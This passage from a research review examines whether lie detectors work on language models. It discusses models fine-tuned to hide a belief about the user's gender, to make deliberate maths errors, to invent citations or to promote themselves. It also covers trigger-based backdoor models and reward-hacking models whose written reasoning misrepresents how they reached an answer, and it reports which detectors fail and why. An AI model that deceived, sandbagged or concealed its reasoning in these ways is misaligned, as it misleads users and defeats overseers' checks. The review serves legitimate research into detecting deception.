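The researchers then built 13 trained liars from two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type treats the user as a woman but denies knowing her gender when asked. For example, it translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form *allée*. Another type makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics, but only in English. Others invent citations or subtly promote themselves over competing models. To create each liar, Cooney and colleagues described the behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's responses, had another model edit them for consistency, and trained the original model on the edited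 responses without the prompt.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The token-probability classifier's accuracy thus fell to chance on the trained liars, while the judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The researchers had trained new versions of all three detectors for each liar, but on examples of prompted lying.

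Part of the collapse comes from the threshold. Each detector in the table flags a reply if it scores higher than 99% of ordinary replies. The Apollo probe's AUROC was still 0.75, but its balanced accuracy at this threshold was close to chance. Setting a better threshold would require labelled lies from the same model, which auditors usually don't have. Earlier results also depend on the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent mistake in how the Apollo probe's released code set its threshold, the share of deceptive replies it caught in one test fell from 96% to 73%.

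This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the trained lies also differ in content from the prompted ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B the secret about the user's gender in its prompt. The follow-up classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and the Apollo probe 0.50, so both fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained lies. A model that keeps one secret and is otherwise honest may lack the general disposition to lie that the follow-up questions detect. This can't fully explain the classifier's failure, because the 2023 classifier recognized lies that GPT-3.5 told about only one topic.

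In *Confidently Deceptive*, a model's reported belief also fails to identify false answers. The paper tested published models that others had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger: a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six of the twelve models reliably did this and gave readable self-assessments. On average, they rated the probability that their false answers were correct at 0.45 to 0.87, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for the falsehoods that other models gave on instruction.

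With a woman's name as the trigger, a version of Qwen2.5 reported a belief of 0.87 in its false answers and 0.89 in its correct ones. The AUROC was 0.53 for reported belief and 0.45 for token probability, so neither measure separated the false answers from the correct ones. In the other five models, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for reported belief and from 0.70 to 0.98 for token probability, which was the better signal in four of them. This reverses the earlier ranking, but all the false answers came from prompts with a trigger and all the correct ones from prompts without, so the test favours any measure that reacts to the trigger itself.

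### Was it a lie?

The monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* labeled only 11–25% of the six models' triggered false answers as deceptive, because the models' reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct. A detector that misses these answers may be failing to detect deception, or the models may believe the answers, which would make them stable errors rather than lies.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned responses, such as an opossum playing dead, from actions taken because of their effect on someone's beliefs, such as a poker player's bluff. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the opossum. One way to check is to change what the audience seems to believe and see whether the behaviour adapts. If a dog whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden,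 and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

Prompted lies are also hard to label. A model playing a dishonest sales agent may be writing fiction as instructed, with nobody to mislead. Smith and colleagues also give evidence that some prompts change what a model believes. An answer given under such a prompt would then be honest in its context even if it contradicts what the model says elsewhere, and a benchmark that compares the two contexts would wrongly label it a lie. A detector's AUROC is measured against these labels, so a low score can come from a bad detector or from bad labels. A high score may mean only that the detector has learned to recognize role-play.

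Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of published models trained to deceive or to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Asking such a model directly is not always reliable, because it may confess to behaviours it was not trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many of these models, did so on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

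The researchers kept only those responses from their own trained lying models in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. But the models had learned from examples of such reasoning and might have been reproducing it without the belief. So the researchers also tested them on new tasks where the belief would be useful but nobody asked about it. The models with a hidden belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new problems, including one disguised as an interview puzzle, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. An earlier model, which another group had trained to believe that the user is a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of the gender tasks.

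This is better evidence than most earlier work offers, but it has a circularity problem, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test set with verified beliefs can therefore contain only lies that some method has exposed. It also favours detectors similar to that method. Cooney and colleagues selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave an advantage to a judge that reads the reasoning, and they attribute part of the judge's score of 0.82 to this. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors, and such training could lower the scores further.

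Some labels are also in doubt in Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, both follow-up classifiers and activation probes had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of its settings. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when a correct answer might help someone do harm. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check this setting's reference answers, and it disagreed with the reference for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. If 34% of the supposed lies were in fact honest, even a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.83 here. The checking model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues don't know how much better labels would change the published results.

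## Does keeping up a lie take extra work that can be measured?

A liar seems to have more to do than an honest speaker. The model playing a sales agent would have to represent that sotorasib targets G12C, answer "G12D", and then make its later answers fit. If keeping track of both answers takes extra work, that work might be measurable even when the lie is fluent and consistent. The idea comes from research on human liars.

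### Slower answers in people

In *Lying Takes Time* (2017), Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues list several reasons why lying might be hard. A liar has to invent a story instead of recalling one, remember the truth well enough not to contradict it, keep it from slipping out, and watch how the listener reacts. In 114 computerized experiments with 3,307 participants, people took about one standard deviation longer to lie than to tell the truth. The difference was smaller, though still large, when participants were told to avoid detection. A separate analysis of 17 studies found that people can defeat such tests with countermeasures.

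Two earlier reviews of interview studies had found almost no delay (0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations). Suchotzki and colleagues blame the measurements, because interviewers often used stopwatches and people answered in their own time. In the computerized experiments, participants responded as fast as they could, and researchers averaged many responses. The delay is therefore well established for averages of quick answers but of little use for judging one statement in a conversation. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* points out that these experiments also lack lies that people tell on their own initiative.

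Some psychologists have tried to make lies easier to spot by making lying harder. In this cognitive approach, interviewers give people an extra task, ask them unexpected questions, or encourage them to say more. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of these techniques and reported a total accuracy of 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. They also reported 67% accuracy for truths alone and 67% for lies alone. The total is higher than both, so the figures must come from different sets of results.

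In *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalysed the data and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that the original analysis mixed human judgements with statistical classification, benefited from unusually poor control results and used unreliable data. Vrij and colleagues rejected these criticisms in *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, replying that both groups had found a modest improvement. The two groups therefore agree that the techniques help a little, but disagree on how much.

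Adding an extra task has the weakest support of the three techniques. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 experiments that measured reaction times with and without added mental load, such as remembering a string of letters or answering in a foreign language. On average, load left the time for lies almost unchanged (1,205 milliseconds without it and 1,201 with it) but slowed truthful answers from 1,019 to 1,054 milliseconds. The gap shrank from 186 to 147 milliseconds, so load made lies slightly harder to detect. Only two of the 21 experiments found the expected increase in the gap. Honest people also need attention to retrieve an answer, so they can be mistaken for liars when they are under load.

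### What a consistency tax would predict

The "consistency tax" is a proposed equivalent for AI systems. For a false claim F and a list of questions Q, it is

cost of answering Q while maintaining F − cost of answering Q truthfully.

The extra work of lying could be measured as the number of tokens, the computing time, the surprisal of the answers or the number of contradictions. The hypothesis predicts that lying takes more work than telling the truth, and that the difference grows under cross-examination because each new answer could contradict an earlier one or other information the model has. This adds a claim about effort to the argument that truth is consistent. None of the experiments described below measured the extra work over a long cross-examination, so that part of the prediction remains untested.

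Computing time is a poor measure of any extra work that lying takes. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, note that a language model uses the same number of operations and the same memory for every forward pass, the computation that produces the next token. A model therefore can't hesitate before a word as a person does, so any extra work has to show up as more tokens or as a different use of the same computation.

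The extra work also depends on the truth remaining present while the model lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examined this in two models that had to tell customers whether they were entitled to something. The researchers translated the hidden states into words and measured how strongly they favoured "yes" over "no". When the customer asked the question, the readings were similar whether the prompt called for honesty or deception. At the first token of the decision, the signal for entitlement was lower under deception. In Qwen3.5-27B, at least, the truth was readable just before the lie, but the signal then dropped sharply. The researchers call the result exploratory and don't claim that the signal represents a belief. If it does, the model may need to keep the truth present only briefly.

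### Does lying take more reasoning?

For models that reason in writing, the simplest measure of effort is length. GPT-OSS wrote more when instructed to state a falsehood, as the previous section described, but length can vary far more between models. In *Confidently Deceptive*, GLM's responses were three to five times as long as the other models', so a length threshold for detecting lies would have to be set separately for each model.

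*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. The models faced dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a teammate's analysis when honesty would cost a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. They chose an option either immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Without reasoning, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Because the researchers set the length of the reasoning, the experiment shows how reasoning affects the choice, not how much reasoning a lie needs. It also measures which action a model recommends, rather than whether it lies about a fact.

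The deceptive recommendations changed more often than the honest ones when Yuan and colleagues paraphrased the dilemma, sampled again or added noise to the activations. Some of this difference would appear even if deception took no extra effort. If a model independently recommends honesty in 80% of samples, a second sample will reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones. But the researchers also compared equal numbers of reasoning texts that changed from honesty to deception and from deception to honesty. They asked for the model's choice after every sentence and found that the model stayed with honesty for longer stretches than with deception.

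Yuan and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to compressibility. They took the hidden states at the end of two reasoning texts that led to the same recommendation and moved in small steps from one state to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation's probability stayed above one half along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. The deceptive states were also less similar to each other, so they may take more bits to describe as a group, although the researchers didn't measure this. In Qwen3 4B, the probability stayed above one half along every path of both kinds until the researchers added noise.

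Deception sometimes takes less reasoning than honesty. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems in which the correct answer was disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy the number while writing something that looked like a solution, so their written reasoning misrepresented how they got the answer.

Wang and colleagues measured the real effort by cutting off the reasoning at various points, making the model answer at once, and recording how often the answer earned the reward. They took the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. If one model can answer correctly after 10% of its reasoning and another only after 90%, the areas are about 0.9 and 0.1. A large area is a sign of cheating. In one mathematics test, this method reached an F1 score of nearly 1, while a much larger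 model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7. F1 combines the share of cheats caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The length of the reasoning didn't help detect cheating, because it changed in much the same way in cheating and honest models during training.

A detector that looks for extra effort would have missed this deception. Deception can take more or less work than honesty, depending on whether it lets the model skip steps that an honest answer would need.

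### Extra steps inside the model

Even with a fixed amount of computation per token, a model could settle on a lie in a later layer than the truth. Dombrowski and Corlouer tested this with statements that a model could complete either correctly or incorrectly, such as one ending in "Paris" or "Rome". They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities. These probabilities approached their final values in earlier layers when Zephyr-7B was told to be truthful than when it was told to lie. Their entropy in the middle and later layers was higher when the model was told to lie.

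The pattern resembles the finding that people respond more slowly when they lie, but Dombrowski and Corlouer note that entropy could be higher simply because there are more possible false answers than true ones. The difference was also much weaker on a set of trivia statements that the model completed correctly less often.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found that lying depended on computation that telling the truth did not need. Before each reply, a chat model processes a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message. When instructed to lie, Llama 3.1 8B combined the subject of the question with the instruction at these tokens, in its middle layers. When the researchers disabled part of the computation at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, the model often told the truth instead. Truthful answers did not depend on these tokens in the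 same way.

This is good evidence that an instructed lie uses extra steps. But any instruction that complicates a question might add steps, for example a request for the capital of a neighbouring country. The comparison was between lying and telling the truth, so it can't separate the steps needed to deceive from those needed to follow a more complicated instruction.

### Residual rank

The most direct test of whether lying makes a model's internal state less compressible comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*. At each layer, the hidden states form a table with one row for every token. A standard decomposition breaks this table down into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, σ, which measures how much of the table lies along that direction. With the values in descending order, residual rank is

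1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (the sum of all σ),

averaged over the layers. If eight directions reproduce the whole table, residual rank is 0. The more the table needs other directions, the higher the residual rank, and the worse the hidden states compress.

A lying model gives a wrong answer, but it may also have learned the right one. Nyoma tried to separate the effects of these two factors with two versions of GPT-2. One learned to answer questions correctly unless a trigger word came first, in which case it gave a wrong answer. The other learned only the wrong answers, so Nyoma treats it as having no correct answer to suppress. If giving a wrong answer were enough to raise residual rank, both models should have high values when they give the same wrong answer.

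Nyoma then tested three instruction-tuned models without further training. A role-play prompt said that the correct answer was false in the story and instructed the models to stay in character. The comparison used only facts that a model stated correctly when asked plainly but misstated in the role-play.

| Model | Honest answer | Lie | Wrong answer without a lie | Pairs in which the lie scored higher |
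|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 | 25 of 25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 34 of 34 |

For GPT-2, the fourth column refers to the model trained only on wrong answers, and the triggered lies had 2.1 to 2.3 times that model's residual rank. For Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3-mini, the column refers to hallucinations, which scored between honest answers and lies.

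Every lie in a fact set came with the same change to the prompt, so a measure that responded only to that change would also order every pair correctly. This is a bigger problem than chance, even though the fact sets are tiny, because coin tosses would order 18 pairs correctly only once in 262,144 attempts.

This problem affects the GPT-2 control too. The lying model's prompts contained a trigger word, but the prompts for the honest condition and the model trained on wrong answers did not. The two conditions without the trigger have almost the same residual rank, so the lying model's higher rank could come from the trigger instead of the lie. A better control would be a model trained to answer truthfully after the same trigger.

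Length alone can raise residual rank, because a table can't have more nonzero singular values than rows. Eight tokens or fewer always give a residual rank of 0. If all the singular values were equal, ten tokens would give 0.20 and twelve would give 0.33. Nyoma therefore lengthened the honest prompts for Qwen2.5 1.5B by repeating the word "Note:" until they matched the lying prompts. This raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap with the lying average of 0.238. The lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs. But the added text didn't match the variety of words in a role-play instruction, and repeated words probably have similar hidden states.

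Nyoma did not repeat this control for Phi-3-mini, which had the largest gap. There is reason for caution about that model because adding filler to the honest prompts reversed the rankings of a probe trained to recognize lies in Qwen. The probe's AUROC on Phi-3-mini fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning it rated almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma considers the result for this model unresolved.

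A bluffing game provides a better comparison, using two prompts of nearly equal length. One instructed the model to win by making the user believe something false, without supplying the falsehood, and the other instructed it to help a teammate. Qwen2.5 7B lied about 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini about 11 of 35, and every lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer to the same question. Length alone is unlikely to explain this, though the prompts also differed in wording and task.

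Uncertainty is another possible cause. Across different questions, hallucinations by Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 0.208 and honest answers 0.176, so a high value could mean either a lie or a difficult question. Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem but requires a matched honest answer. Nyoma's method can identify the lie in a pair without labels, but it assumes that exactly one of the answers is a lie. Someone who can get an honest answer by changing the prompt could also compare the two answers directly, as the MASK benchmark does.

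No one appears to have independently replicated the results of *Rift*. They justify testing residual rank with better-matched prompts, but don't yet show that residual rank measures a conflict between the information stored in a model and its output.

### When a falsehood costs nothing extra

Even in people, practice may remove the extra effort of lying. Suchotzki and colleagues describe a theory in which lies become easier with rehearsal and telling the truth can sometimes be harder than lying. Fine-tuning a model to give a false answer is like very thorough rehearsal. It changes the parameters until the false answer has a high probability, and the model then performs the same number of operations as before. The model could go straight from "sotorasib" to "G12D" without first retrieving the correct answer, G12C.

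After training on wrong answers, Nyoma's control model, GPT-2 small, had a residual rank of 0.077, practically the same as the 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma assumes that this model had no knowledge of the truth, but the training may not have erased everything GPT-2 had already learned from ordinary text. The low residual rank could therefore mean either that the model retained the truth and gave trained false answers with no sign of conflict, or that it had lost the truth and its answers were stable errors.

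Follow-up questions do not necessarily make lying take extra work again. A model that has learned to swap "north" and "south" can apply the same rule to towns it has never been asked about. Extra work is more plausible when the model must keep using what it hides, like the belief about a user's gender that shaped translations while the model denied it. But the detectors in the previous section did badly on trained lies of this type, so any extra work did not give them a reliable signal.

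A developer could also train away the extra work, deliberately or by accident. When Nyoma prompted models to make their lies sound natural, residual rank rose, though the longer prompt may explain the increase. Prompting a model to hide a lie is a much weaker test than training it with a penalty on residual rank, and Nyoma leaves open whether such training could produce a model that still encodes the truth and lies without the extra rank.
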